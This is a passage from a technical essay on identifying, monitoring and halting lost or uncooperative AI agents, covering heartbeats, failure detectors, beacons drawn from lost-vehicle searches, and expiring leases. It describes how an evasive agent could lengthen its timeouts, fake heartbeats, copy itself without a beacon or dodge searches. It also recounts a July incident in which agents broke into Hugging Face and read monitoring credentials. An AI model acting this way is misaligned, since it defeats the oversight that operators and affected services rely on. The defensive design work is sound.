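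Staufer and colleagues drew these figures from documents and did not test the agents. Developers of only four of the 30 agents gave substantive comments, so some products may have undocumented controls. The figures are also nearly a year old, and signing may have spread since.

Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and content scrapers apart. Some developers see no need for websites to make this distinction. Perplexity argues that its assistant works like a human assistant when it fetches pages for a user, and so need not obey the files in which websites list what bots should not visit. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Developers have a reason to keep their agents anonymous, because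 websites can block agents they recognise.

### Privacy, stolen identities and agents that never register

An identifier that leads investigators to a person can also help others track that person. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that a data breach could expose IDs to the public. Ganesan adds that services could compare hardware attestations to follow one machine from site to site. The usual reply is that an ID need not display a name, just as a car's number plate leads to its owner only through a registry. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's identity and release it for purposes such as legal action. This seems a reasonable compromise, but a company under attack at the weekend may have to wait for the intermediary to respond.

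Forged IDs are easier to guard against than stolen keys. Someone could alter an ID on its way to a service, invent a false one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues would counter these attacks with encrypted connections, signed IDs and cryptographic links between an ID and the agent's output. These measures don't stop a thief who has the real key. In one 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using the AI tools already installed there to search for them. Keys that cannot leave the hardware would have prevented much of this theft. But an attacker who hijacks the agent can still use its valid identity for anything its mandate allows, and the log will lead to an innocent operator.

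Registration is harder to enforce for agents built on downloaded models, because no company controls the operator's access to the model. In Ramil and colleagues' system, every new identity requires a fee, which makes it expensive to register thousands of false ones but does nothing about an agent that never registers. Chan and colleagues would have services slow down agents without IDs, and they note that encrypted web connections became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers and search engines pushed for them. But the services would still accept agents without IDs, so an unregistered agent could keep working.

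Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fall short. They propose a new kind of company that AIs run but humans own, with the owners' names on record. The company could hold property and make contracts, but only actions carrying its digital certificate would legally count as its own. They would make such rules mandatory at chokepoints such as access to computing power and US markets. This might attract agents that need to trade openly, but it offers little to an agent that steals its computing power, or to one that passes for a human visitor, as six products in the Index already try to do.

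Identifying the source of a problem does not necessarily stop it. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their system can prove who is liable for a loss but cannot make that person pay more than the collateral already locked in. Before the July break-in, OpenAI had identified the evaluation at fault but let it run, while Hugging Face later locked out agents it could not identify. Control is also harder across company boundaries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation can govern its own agents by itself, but once they operate on shared platforms or the open internet, it depends on controls that others run.

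An identifier helps stop an agent when it is attached to something the operator can revoke. Ramil and colleagues describe a case in which a trading agent submits a $50,000 trade and its owner, suspecting a fault, revokes its authority a minute later. Large trades in their system wait about thirteen minutes before going through, and a revocation takes about four minutes to become final, so the trade fails. If the owner waited ten minutes, the revocation would probably come too late. Revocation can block the trade only because the wallet program checks the agent's authority before every trade. The agent's process keeps running, and any service that does not check the register for revocations will continue to accept its requests.

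## Heartbeats and how operators notice silence

An identifier is useful only once someone has a reason to look for an agent. An agent's heartbeat can provide that reason by stopping.

### From missed messages to a lost agent

The basic design needs an interval $T$ and a number of misses $k$:

1. The agent sends a message to a monitor every $T$ seconds.
2. The monitor counts a miss each time an interval passes without a message, and resets the count when one arrives.
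3. After $k$ misses in a row, it declares the agent lost and alerts the operator.
4. If a message arrives later, it withdraws the declaration.

Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, each agent declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds, and the server marks it unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a message. In one example, a web-browsing agent with a ten-second interval sends its last message at 17:01:39, and the server marks it unreachable at 17:02:04.

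Some systems respond to silence in stages. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, has each machine report every ten seconds. Kubernetes' *KEP-589* explains that, by default, the system sends no new work to a machine that has been silent for 40 seconds, but waits five minutes before it starts removing the work already there.

### Why no timeout is always right

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) considers networks with no upper limit on how long a message or a step of computation can take. In such a network, a monitor that has received nothing cannot tell whether the agent has crashed or its message is late. A monitor that waits 30 seconds receives nothing from a crashed agent or from a healthy agent whose message takes 31 seconds. Waiting an hour doesn't help if the message takes 61 minutes.

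Chandra and Toueg therefore allow a detector to make mistakes and describe it by two properties. Completeness means that it eventually suspects every process that has crashed, and accuracy limits how often it suspects healthy ones. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none.

One practical detector lengthens a process's timeout after each false alarm. This suits a process that is slow but not trying to evade detection. An evasive agent could deliberately send heartbeats late to lengthen its timeout, then stay silent for longer before anyone noticed.

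Isis, an older system that Chandra and Toueg discuss, made every suspicion of a crash correct by forcing any wrongly suspected process to crash. An operator can do this only to an agent they can still reach.

### A level of suspicion

The phi accrual detector replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number that rises as the silence continues. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, define it as

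$$\varphi = -\log_{10} P_{\text{later}}(t_{\text{now}} - T_{\text{last}})$$

where $T_{\text{last}}$ is when the last heartbeat arrived and $P_{\text{later}}(t)$ is the probability that the next one comes more than $t$ seconds after it. The detector estimates this probability by fitting a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the gaps between recent heartbeats. In theory, an operator who acts at $\varphi = 1$ is wrong about 10% of the time, at $\varphi = 2$ about 1%, and at $\varphi = 3$ about 0.1%.

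Suppose an agent's heartbeats arrive ten seconds apart on average, with a standard deviation of one second. After 12 seconds of silence, $\varphi$ is about 1.6, and after 13.1 seconds it reaches 3. If a less regular network raises the standard deviation to three seconds, $\varphi$ takes 19.3 seconds to reach 3. An operator can stop assigning work to the agent at a low value of $\varphi$ and page someone at a higher one.

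The percentages are less reliable than they look. Hayashibara and colleagues tested the detector for a week on a connection between Switzerland and Japan, with about ten heartbeats a second. A threshold of 8 should mean one mistake in 100 million, but single lost messages kept causing false alarms until the threshold was raised to between 8 and 12. One lost message doubles the usual gap, which is almost impossible under the bell curve. Operators therefore have to choose the threshold by testing.

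Later detectors use other statistical models, but *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compared 13 detectors and found none that was best in every setting. Sending heartbeats ten times as often cut false suspicions by 99% when detection had to happen within a tenth of a second. When half a second was allowed, the slower rate did slightly better. Operators of long-running agents can usually wait much longer than that, so they probably gain little from very frequent heartbeats.

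### How many false alarms to expect

With the basic design, detection takes about $kT$ seconds. If the network loses each message independently with probability $p$, a false alarm needs $k$ losses in a row, which has probability $p^k$. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so each agent causes about

$$\frac{86{,}400}{T} \times p^k$$

false alarms a day. For $T = 10$ seconds, $p = 1\%$ and $k = 3$, this is $8{,}640 \times 0.000001$, or about 0.009. That is one false alarm every four months for a single agent, but about 86 a day across 10,000 agents. The table shows how the result changes with $k$.

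| Misses before an alarm | Detection time | False alarms per agent per day | False alarms per day, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 s | 0.86 | 8,640 |
| 3 | 30 s | 0.009 | 86 |
| 4 | 40 s | 0.00009 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50 s | 0.0000009 | 0.009 |

If one of the 10,000 agents is lost each day, an operator whose alarm goes off after three missed heartbeats has to find it among 87 alarms. Waiting for a fourth miss delays the alarm by ten seconds and removes nearly all the false alarms. This is a good trade for most agents, given that OpenAI took days to trace the intrusion in July.

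The ASP limit of 2.5 intervals tolerates only one lost message, so it corresponds to the first row. Its false alarm rate should be much lower in practice because the protocol normally runs over connections that resend lost data.

### When many agents go silent at once

These figures hold only if losses are independent, and real networks often lose messages in bursts. In the week-long test by Hayashibara and colleagues, about 0.4% of heartbeats went missing although neither machine failed. If losses at that rate were independent, an agent that sent a heartbeat every ten seconds, with an alarm after three misses in a row, would cause a false alarm about once every five years. But the five longest bursts each lasted between about 50 seconds and two minutes, long enough to trigger the alarm, so there would have been at least five false alarms in that one week.

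Many agents may also share a network, a cloud region or a monitor. If a shared connection fails for a minute, the operator may get 10,000 alarms even though no agent is lost.

The monitoring can fail as well. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a case from October 2025. Amazon's cloud has a management system that checks its physical servers every few minutes and holds a lease on each, a permission that expires unless the system renews it. When a database that the checks relied on failed, leases began to time out across the fleet, although customers' running machines stayed healthy. After the database returned, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers took another three hours to restore all the leases.

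Later that morning, a separate system that checks the health of network equipment began marking healthy machines as failed and taking them out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removals. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity they can take out. A similar limit would be sensible for any system that automatically kills or replaces silent agents.

Kubernetes has a safeguard for many machines going silent at once. According to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, it treats a whole zone as unhealthy once 55% of the machines there stop reporting. If no machine in any zone is reporting, it treats its own connection as the problem and stops removing work from the silent machines.

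However, agents can stop en masse. Many of the July agents did, and a monitor with such a rule might have treated their silence as a network fault. A second monitor on a separate network would help, because it would still receive heartbeats if only the first monitor's connection had failed.

### What a heartbeat proves

A heartbeat shows that something with the agent's credential was running and could reach the monitor, but not that the agent was doing its task. The July agents could have sent perfect heartbeats throughout the break-in.

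Watching for activity instead of heartbeats also works poorly, because healthy agents are often idle. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 coding-agent sessions and found that the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools. Most idle periods lasted between one and ten minutes, often while the agent waited for a person or a sub-agent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) also warns that a single idle timeout misfires on models that reason without producing visible output.

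Where the heartbeat comes from also matters. *Muslim* (2026), a paper on an Arabic voice assistant, describes a website that kept responding normally after the machine running the agent had gone silent, so checking the website didn't reveal the failure. The developers made the agent send heartbeats to a monitor outside both systems. But a separate thread (a part of a program that runs alongside the rest) can keep sending heartbeats after the agent's main loop has frozen, so the ASP draft recommends sending them from the main loop.

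### Heartbeats that carry more

A heartbeat can include more evidence, but each version still leaves room for a faulty or uncooperative agent.

| What the monitor receives | What it shows | Could a stuck agent pass? | Could an uncooperative agent pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain heartbeat | Something with the credential is running | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| Count of completed steps | The loop is moving | Yes, if it repeats a useless step | Yes |
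| Model's report of its stage | What the model reports about its task | Yes | Yes |
| Answer to a fresh challenge | Something with the key is responding now | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| Message from the host | The machine is running | Yes | Yes |
| Program measurement signed by hardware | The approved program was loaded | Yes | Yes, unless it has replaced the program |

The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* server can use a step counter to mark an agent as stalled if it has active work but the count stops rising. Tasks that are waiting for approval or for another agent do not trigger this marking. The time limit can vary by task, because generating an image may take much longer than writing a paragraph.

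Asking the model how far it has got is less reliable. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had models end each message in a simulated customer-service task with a tag for their current stage, then compared the tags with the true state. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90% of the time before acting and nearly 90% after finishing, but less than 12% of the time in between. GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task but correctly tagged only 48% of completed tasks. It also wrapped its tags in a format that the strict checker rejected, so its official score was zero. An operator who relied on such reports could mistake a finished agent for a stuck one even if the agent wasn't trying to mislead.

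To guard against recorded replies, the monitor sends a new random number each time, and the agent returns it signed with its private key. The optional probe in the ASP draft is simpler, since any successful response counts. If an agent has stopped sending heartbeats but still answers the probe, the fault is probably in its reporting. The probe cannot reach agents behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections.

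A message from the host is harder for the agent to forge if the agent has no control over the host, but it also reveals less about the agent. Kubernetes heartbeats come from the machine, not the program running on it, so they can continue after an agent has crashed or copied itself elsewhere. *HearthNet* (2026), a design for smart-home agents, tracks the agent more directly by having the server that relays its messages announce any unexpected disconnection. This needs no action from a crashed agent, but it would miss one that had frozen with its connection open.

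Hardware can provide stronger evidence about the software. A secure processor measures the program as it loads and signs the result with a key the program cannot read. An agent that swapped in a different program would fail the check. But Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, points out that the signature shows which code was loaded but doesn't show whether the agent still has permission to run. The approved program can also carry out harmful instructions from the model without its code changing.

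Reports from others are therefore a useful addition. The ASP draft lets a supervisor report a crash and other agents report unanswered calls. If an agent reports that it is healthy while several others get no reply from it, the server shows both reports and the operator can investigate. These checks are optional, and they help only if the agent interacts with others that report honestly.

### Which way the heartbeat travels

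An agent can send a heartbeat to its operator to help the operator notice problems. If the heartbeat stops, the operator gets an alarm, but the agent may keep working. The operator can also send a heartbeat to the agent to renew its permission to act, so that the agent can lose its credentials if the heartbeat stops.

Product descriptions can obscure this difference, and some developers use "heartbeat" to mean something else. In *CORAL* (2026), a system in which agents search for solutions to open-ended problems, a heartbeat is a scheduled interruption that prompts an agent to reflect on its work. Agents can change the schedule.

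Which side sends the heartbeat also determines who can fake it. An uncooperative agent can send the operator reassuring heartbeats as long as it has the credential to do so, but it would need the operator's signing key to fake a permission heartbeat. In Deochake's design, the services the agent uses check the signature themselves.

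## Beacons and the record of lost submersibles, aircraft and satellites

When an agent's heartbeat stops, its operator learns that something is wrong but not where to look. A beacon is a signal that shows a searcher where something is and whose it is. Vehicles have carried beacons for decades, and some cases where they went missing despite having one are well documented.

A beacon should have its own power, channel and trigger. Its own power supply lets it keep transmitting after the main supply fails. A separate channel lets it transmit without the link that carries commands and data, which may be the part that broke. Its own trigger lets it start without an order from a pilot or operator, who may be unable to give one.

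### Two submersibles under Antarctic ice

Autosub2 was an uncrewed British research submarine. On 16 February 2005 it dived under the Fimbul ice shelf, a floating sheet of ice on the Antarctic coast, and did not come back. Radio barely travels through seawater, so the vehicle carried an acoustic beacon, which normally chirped every ten minutes. If the vehicle aborted its mission, the beacon's transmitter dropped on a 15-metre cable and chirped every minute instead. A power failure in the release circuit also triggered the drop and the faster chirps, so the beacon could still work if the rest of the vehicle failed.

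Six hours into Autosub2's mission, the crew of the support ship heard a chirp from its beacon every minute. They timed the signal from three positions and placed the vehicle 17.5 km from its starting point, within 200 metres of its planned track. Five days later they got almost the same position and picked up a strong signal from 26 km away. They had located Autosub2, but it lay under 250 metres of ice, some 15 km from the edge of the shelf, according to Griffiths and Trembanis (2007). The team could not reach it and abandoned it, as the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* recounts.

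The signal also did not show what caused the loss. Either an abort command or a loss of power could have dropped the transmitter, and Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, judged the two equally likely. An agent's operator might similarly know which machine the agent is on but not whether it crashed or halted on purpose.

A faulty navigation sensor sent a later vehicle, Autosub3, the wrong way in the Celtic Sea, where there was no ice overhead. The vehicle hit the seabed and became tangled in a discarded fishing net. Its emergency beacon gave the crew an estimated position, and the National Oceanography Centre reports that another ship collected it a few weeks later.

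Ran, the University of Gothenburg's seven-metre underwater vehicle, disappeared under the Dotson ice shelf in early 2024. When it missed its rendezvous, the ship broke off its journey home to look for it. *Underwater Droid AUV Ran Has Gone Missing Under An Antarctic Glacier* (2024) describes unsuccessful searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration concluded that Ran was very likely still deep under the shelf. The helicopters and drones could have spotted it only in open water. The acoustic search could have failed because Ran was no longer transmitting, out of range or behind an obstacle, and the ship's crew could not have told which.

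### The F-35B that flew on alone

On 17 September 2023, a US Marine Corps pilot ejected from an F-35B fighter jet in heavy rain near Charleston, South Carolina. The jet flew on for 11 minutes and 21 seconds and crashed about 64 nautical miles (119 km) away. Searchers took 27 hours to find it.

Aircraft normally identify themselves to air traffic control with a transponder, which answers radar signals with a code. Graham (2024), in *2nd Marine Aircraft Wing releases command investigation into F-35B Lightning II mishap*, explains that a single electrical event knocked out the F-35B's transponder, both primary radios and two navigation systems. The transponder and radios failed together even though they were separate channels.

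Controllers at Charleston followed an unlabelled radar echo for nearly six minutes. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the F-35 Mishap* (2024) found that the lack of a transponder code made it difficult to track the jet and hand its track from one radar centre to the next. The jet's stealth design and its descent below the radar's view also made tracking harder.

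The search began around a lake near where Charleston last had contact with the jet, although the jet had flown on for almost six more minutes. That night, two other radar centres supplied last positions about 32 nautical miles apart. Around midday, the Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer organisation, used the radar returns to plot a possible flight path, and the search moved to the area around the town of Hemingway. A fire chief found the wreckage there after a resident described a flash and a loud bang.

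A lost agent's trail can be split among companies in the same way. If they all record the same identifier, they can join their records quickly. Otherwise someone has to reconstruct the path from fragments, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July 2026.

### A satellite that transmitted unnoticed

IMAGE, a NASA satellite launched in 2000, missed a routine contact on 18 December 2005. International Business Times reported that NASA tried to restart it during an eclipse in 2007, failed, and gave up on the mission. But the satellite could reset itself if its battery ran low. According to American Scientist's *Satellite Lost and Found*, it probably did so in Earth's shadow sometime between 2014 and 2016.

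In January 2018 Scott Tilley, an amateur who was looking for a different satellite, picked up a signal from IMAGE. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Tilley then found the signal in recordings from May 2017, and another amateur found it in recordings from October 2016. IMAGE had been transmitting for at least fifteen months before anyone recognised it. NASA used five antennas to check the signal, according to *NASA confirms re-discovered IMAGE satellite* (2018), and had to recreate outdated software to work with the satellite again.

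An agent can come back in a similar way, for example if someone restarts a suspended virtual machine a year later. An operator who gives up on a silent agent should therefore revoke its credentials, keep its identifier on record, and continue monitoring for its signal.

### What searchers can learn from silence

If searchers listen for a beacon in one area and hear nothing, the object is less likely to be there, but they can't rule the area out. Suppose the chance that the object is in the area is $p$, and the chance that a search would detect it there is $d$. The search can fail because the object is there and the searchers miss it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or because the object is elsewhere, which has probability $1-p$. After a failed search, the chance that the object is in the area is therefore

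$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)} = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.8$, this is $0.1/0.6$, or about 0.17. But if the beacon is dead, $d$ is zero and the probability stays at 0.5, because listening for a dead beacon provides no information.

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon with its own battery, designed to start on contact with water. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days but detected no signal. Sonar searches of other areas in 2009 and 2010 also failed.

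In July 2010, French investigators asked a group of analysts to map where the wreck of Air France Flight 447 was likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the analysts combined three kinds of evidence. The aircraft's last messages limited the area to a circle with a radius of 40 nautical miles. In nine earlier accidents where pilots lost control at cruising altitude, every aircraft came down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. The analysts also used winds and currents to trace the bodies found on the surface back towards the crash site, but gave this less weight because the currents were so uncertain.

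The analysts then adjusted the map for each failed search. They estimated that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash and that the ships had a 90% chance of detecting a working one nearby. If the two beacons failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If the crash would destroy either both or neither, the chance was 72%. The analysts thought the second case more likely and used 77%. They therefore lowered the probability that the wreckage was in the area the ships had covered, but kept that area on the map.

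The analysts still doubted the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck lay in one of that map's high-probability areas, which the ships had already covered in 2009. A new sonar search started near the centre of the circle in 2011 and found the wreck within a week. Investigators later recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a charged battery, but it produced no signal. Welsh's *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the search would have failed if the analysts had ruled out the area the ships had covered.

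Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, accepts that estimating the wreck's location and the beacons' condition together would have been better. The table shows this joint estimate for a single beacon, assuming the same 80% chance of survival and 90% chance of detection.

| Chance the object is in the area, before the search | After silence | Chance the beacon is dead, before the search | After silence |
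|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| 95% | 84% | 20% | 63% |

The more confident searchers are about the location, the more likely it is that silence means the beacon has failed. An operator who is almost sure that an agent is on a particular machine, but receives no signal, should check that machine by other means before looking elsewhere.

### Remote ID for drones

The United States requires most drones to carry a beacon called Remote ID, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes as a digital licence plate. Like AI agents, drones are numerous and have many owners. The FAA counted about 2.4 million in the country at the end of 2022.

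A drone can have Remote ID built in or use an add-on module. *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that the module continuously broadcasts a unique identifier, the time, and the drone's position, altitude and speed. The module also broadcasts the take-off point, while the built-in version can broadcast the operator's location during the flight. The signal uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone or other device can receive it. The owner's name is in a registry that the FAA does not generally open to the public.

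The FAA originally wanted drones to report over the internet as well, but dropped the plan in 2021 because of practical difficulties. Drones can therefore identify themselves without an internet connection, but only to a nearby receiver.

Police also had trouble using the signal. The local forces and other non-federal agencies that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. To find out who owned a drone, an officer had to ask one of 25 FAA agents nationwide, who typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed said this would significantly delay their response. By January 2026, more than two years after the deadline for drone operators to comply, the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up registrations directly. GAO notes in its updates to the audit that the Justice Department chose not to take part and that an app planned by the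 Department of Homeland Security is still an open item.

Compliance is harder to assess. When the deadline arrived in September 2023, the FAA acknowledged that many operators might find it difficult or impossible to comply in time, and it delayed enforcement by six months. AIN's *FAA Study Led by Embry-Riddle Warns of Drone Flights above 400 Feet* (2025) reports that research using Remote ID signals around 43 airports and heliports found drones frequently flying above the legal ceiling of 400 feet, so carrying a beacon did not ensure that operators followed other rules. Counting drones that carry no beacon requires another way to detect them. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* (2025) describes an FAA-funded project that combines detection data with registrations and surveys.

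A beacon requirement can still help with operators who ignore it. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID may help the FBI distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones that might have a criminal purpose. Beacons could help distinguish agents in the same way, but only if most legitimate agents carried them.

### A beacon for a software agent

A beacon for a software agent can follow the same design rule. It would have its own power in the sense that it runs on a machine and an account that the agent does not control. It would also have its own channel, a network connection that stays up when the operator cuts off the agent. Its own trigger would be an event that someone else can observe, such as a missed heartbeat or the agent's credential appearing on an unapproved machine.

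The beacon could publish the following information, with more sensitive details open to fewer people.

| Information | Why a searcher needs it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance identifier | To distinguish this copy from others | Anyone |
| Contact address for complaints and stop requests | To reach someone who can act | Anyone |
| Status, such as normal or out of contact | To judge how urgent the problem is | Anyone |
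| Time, counter and digital signature | To detect forgeries and duplicates | Anyone |
| Host, account and model provider | To know where to halt the agent | Operator, host and provider |
| Parent agent and mandate | To find related agents and their orders | Operator and authorised investigators |
| Operator's legal name | To establish who is responsible | Authorised investigators |

The beacon's information should appear in both a registry outside the operator's control and a signed label on the agent's outgoing requests. The registry would let a searcher look up an agent from anywhere and would keep its history after it disappears. The label would reach the people affected by the agent's actions, who may not know which registry to search. It needs only the identifier, contact address and signature. The registry entry could update every ten minutes in normal conditions and every minute after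 contact is lost, like Autosub2's chirps. Someone would also have to answer messages sent to the contact address at weekends, and investigators would need fast access to the restricted details, which police did not have when Remote ID began.

The agent itself is the obvious sender, but its host or model provider would usually be better.

| Sender | What it can report | Could the agent silence it? | When it loses track of the agent |
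|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or its loop program | Task and current step | Yes | When the agent crashes or stops cooperating |
| Host | Machine, account and network traffic | Only by taking over the host's own systems | When the program moves to another host |
| Model provider | Account and network address behind each call | Only by breaking into the provider | When the program switches to another model |

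The host and the provider can also check each other's reports. If the host reports that a program has stopped but the provider still receives calls with the program's credential, the program has probably moved or someone has copied the credential. The provider can then report the address the calls come from, although this may belong to a relay rather than the new host.

Both senders have to be out of the agent's reach. The July agents read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors, so a beacon on the same systems might not have been safe. Neither sender would help with an agent that runs a downloaded model on stolen computers.

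A beacon would have helped only partly in the July incident. The agents' programs stayed on OpenAI's own servers, so a beacon reporting their location would have shown nothing unusual throughout. Labelling the agents' requests could have been more useful, since Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it. But the agents launched their attack through another company's machine hosted at Modal, and the labels would probably not have passed beyond that machine. Modal could have traced the traffic to OpenAI if it had kept the labels in its logs and someone had asked.

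### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

A search for a submarine ends when someone finds it, but an agent can run in many places at once. If an operator finds ten beacons, an eleventh copy may still be running without transmitting. To know how many copies should exist, the operator needs records of who started each one, and the count will be wrong if an agent has copied itself without leaving a record.

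An operator searching for an agent also has much less to go on when deciding where to look. The analysts in the Air France search could limit their search to a circle because an aircraft can fly only so far in a few minutes. The closest equivalent for an agent is the set of accounts and machines its credentials can reach, which grows whenever it obtains another credential. The formula for a failed search still works for a single instance if the operator treats each account as an area. But the formula assumes that the object does not react to the search, and an agent avoiding contact could move to an account the operator has already checked or to one where it is unlikely to be detected.

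A beacon can also fail to reveal that an agent has been copied. If the copy includes the beacon's key, two signals carry the same identifier, which exposes the duplication. But a copy without the key transmits nothing, while the original's beacon keeps transmitting as normal. Hosts could refuse to run agents that have no registered beacon, but they would first have to recognise the program as an agent, and a copy on a hijacked computer would never face the check.

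## Dead-man switches and permissions that expire

Finding a lost agent can take days, so it helps if the agent loses its ability to act without anyone having to find it. A dead-man switch halts a system when it stops receiving an expected signal from its controller. Railways have long used these switches in case a driver collapses, and a fatal accident in Australia shows how they can fail.

### The pedal at Waterfall

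On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned near Waterfall, New South Wales, killing the driver and six passengers. It was travelling at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit. The driver had to keep a foot pedal in its middle position or hold a handle twisted. If the driver did neither, the emergency brakes should have come on.

A special commission of inquiry found that the driver had gone into cardiac arrest and that the weight of the driver's legs had kept the pedal in position. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* describes tests with three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight (about 118 kg). People heavier than 110 kg could hold the pedal down without trying if they rested both feet far enough forward. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between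 39 and 54 newtons.

The dead-man system passed its functional tests after the accident, so it had not malfunctioned. An instructor had reported the flaw in 1988, and in 1991 the manufacturer conceded that a driver over 115 kg could in theory hold the pedal in position with the weight of their legs alone. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had fixed the flaw. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, describes the same weakness in its report on another accident.

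Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging a flagstick against it. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 carriages they sampled, although maintenance staff may have made some of them.

The pedal detected weight, which showed that someone was in the seat but not that anyone was driving. Some other trains had a vigilance control, which applies the brakes if the driver neither operates the controls nor responds to a warning light and then a sound. A study for the commission concluded that this control would have prevented the crash. But the NSW Ministry of Transport did not consider it a complete substitute for a dead-man system, because a train could reach a dangerous speed before the warnings finished.

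### How a lease works

The software equivalent is a lease, a permission that ends at a set time unless it is renewed. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for workstations that keep copies of files from a shared server:

1. **Grant.** A workstation requests a file and receives a copy with a lease of, say, ten seconds. The server will not let anyone change the file during that time without the workstation's approval.
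2. **Use.** Five seconds later, the workstation can use its copy again without asking.
3. **Renewal.** After ten seconds, it has to extend the lease before it uses the copy again.
4. **Expiry.** If someone else wants to change the file and the workstation does not respond, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change.

The last step is the useful one for lost agents because the server doesn't have to reach the workstation or work out whether it has crashed or is only cut off. Short leases also added little to the server's total load. In the system that Gray and Cheriton studied, the load was 4.5% higher with ten-second leases than with leases that never expired.

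Both sides need reasonably accurate clocks. If the server grants a lease of length $t_s$, the holder should rely on it only for

$$t_c = t_s - d - \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the time the lease takes to arrive and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for clock error. With a ten-second lease, a delay of 0.1 seconds and an allowance of one second, the holder stops after 8.9 seconds. The dangerous errors are a fast clock at the server and a slow one at the holder, because the holder may then keep using a lease that the server considers over. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals.

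Gray and Cheriton assumed that the workstation would respect its lease's deadline. An agent might not, so its lease has to be service-enforced, meaning that the services the agent uses check the expiry time against their own clocks.

Even a well-behaved agent can act after its lease has expired. Suppose an agent prepares a payment and checks that its lease is valid, but its host goes to sleep before it sends the payment. The lease expires and the operator starts a replacement. When the host wakes, the first agent sends the payment, though the replacement may already have paid the bill.

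Giving each new lease a higher number prevents this. If the first agent's lease is number 7 and the replacement's is number 8, the payment service records that it has received number 8 and refuses anything lower. Engineers call this a fence. Zhu and Wang tested fences on simulated services where an action was already scheduled when the operator tried to stop it. In three runs, the operator only cancelled the task or withdrew the authority at its source, and the action still went through. In four runs with a fence at the service, including one with a restart and one with an outdated process, the service rejected the action.

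A similar method works for agents that rewrite their own code. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats these agents as a series of generations. Each new version gets a fresh number, and the old version loses its authority in the same step, so a crash halfway through cannot leave both active. A version restored from a backup also gets a fresh number and cannot reuse permissions that the operator has withdrawn.

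### Expiry and revocation

Revoking a permission means withdrawing it before it expires. This can be faster than waiting, but someone has to decide to do it, and the revocation has to reach every service that checks the permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential and unusual patterns of calls. An operator who has forgotten an agent will miss all of these, but the agent's lease will still expire.

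The web has gradually moved from revocation towards expiry. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer can revoke if someone steals the matching private key. Browsers used to ask the issuer whether a certificate was still good, but they usually accepted it if the issuer didn't reply, so an attacker who could intercept the connection could block the check and use a revoked certificate. Google's Chrome stopped making most of these live checks in 2012, and Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of free certificates, shut down its service for answering them in August 2025. Browsers still use lists of revoked certificates.

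Certificates have become shorter-lived. From September 2020 their maximum lifetime was 398 days. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules, voted to reduce it to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last about six days.

Six days is still a long time for an agent, which can do a lot in a minute. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated how many operations agents complete after an authority withdraws their permission. One scenario had a single agent performing 100 operations per tick (the simulation's unit of time), and the other had ten slower agents in a delegation chain.

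| How the permission ends | What limits further operations | One fast agent | Ten slower agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority sends out a revocation | Speed × delivery time | 500 | 15 |
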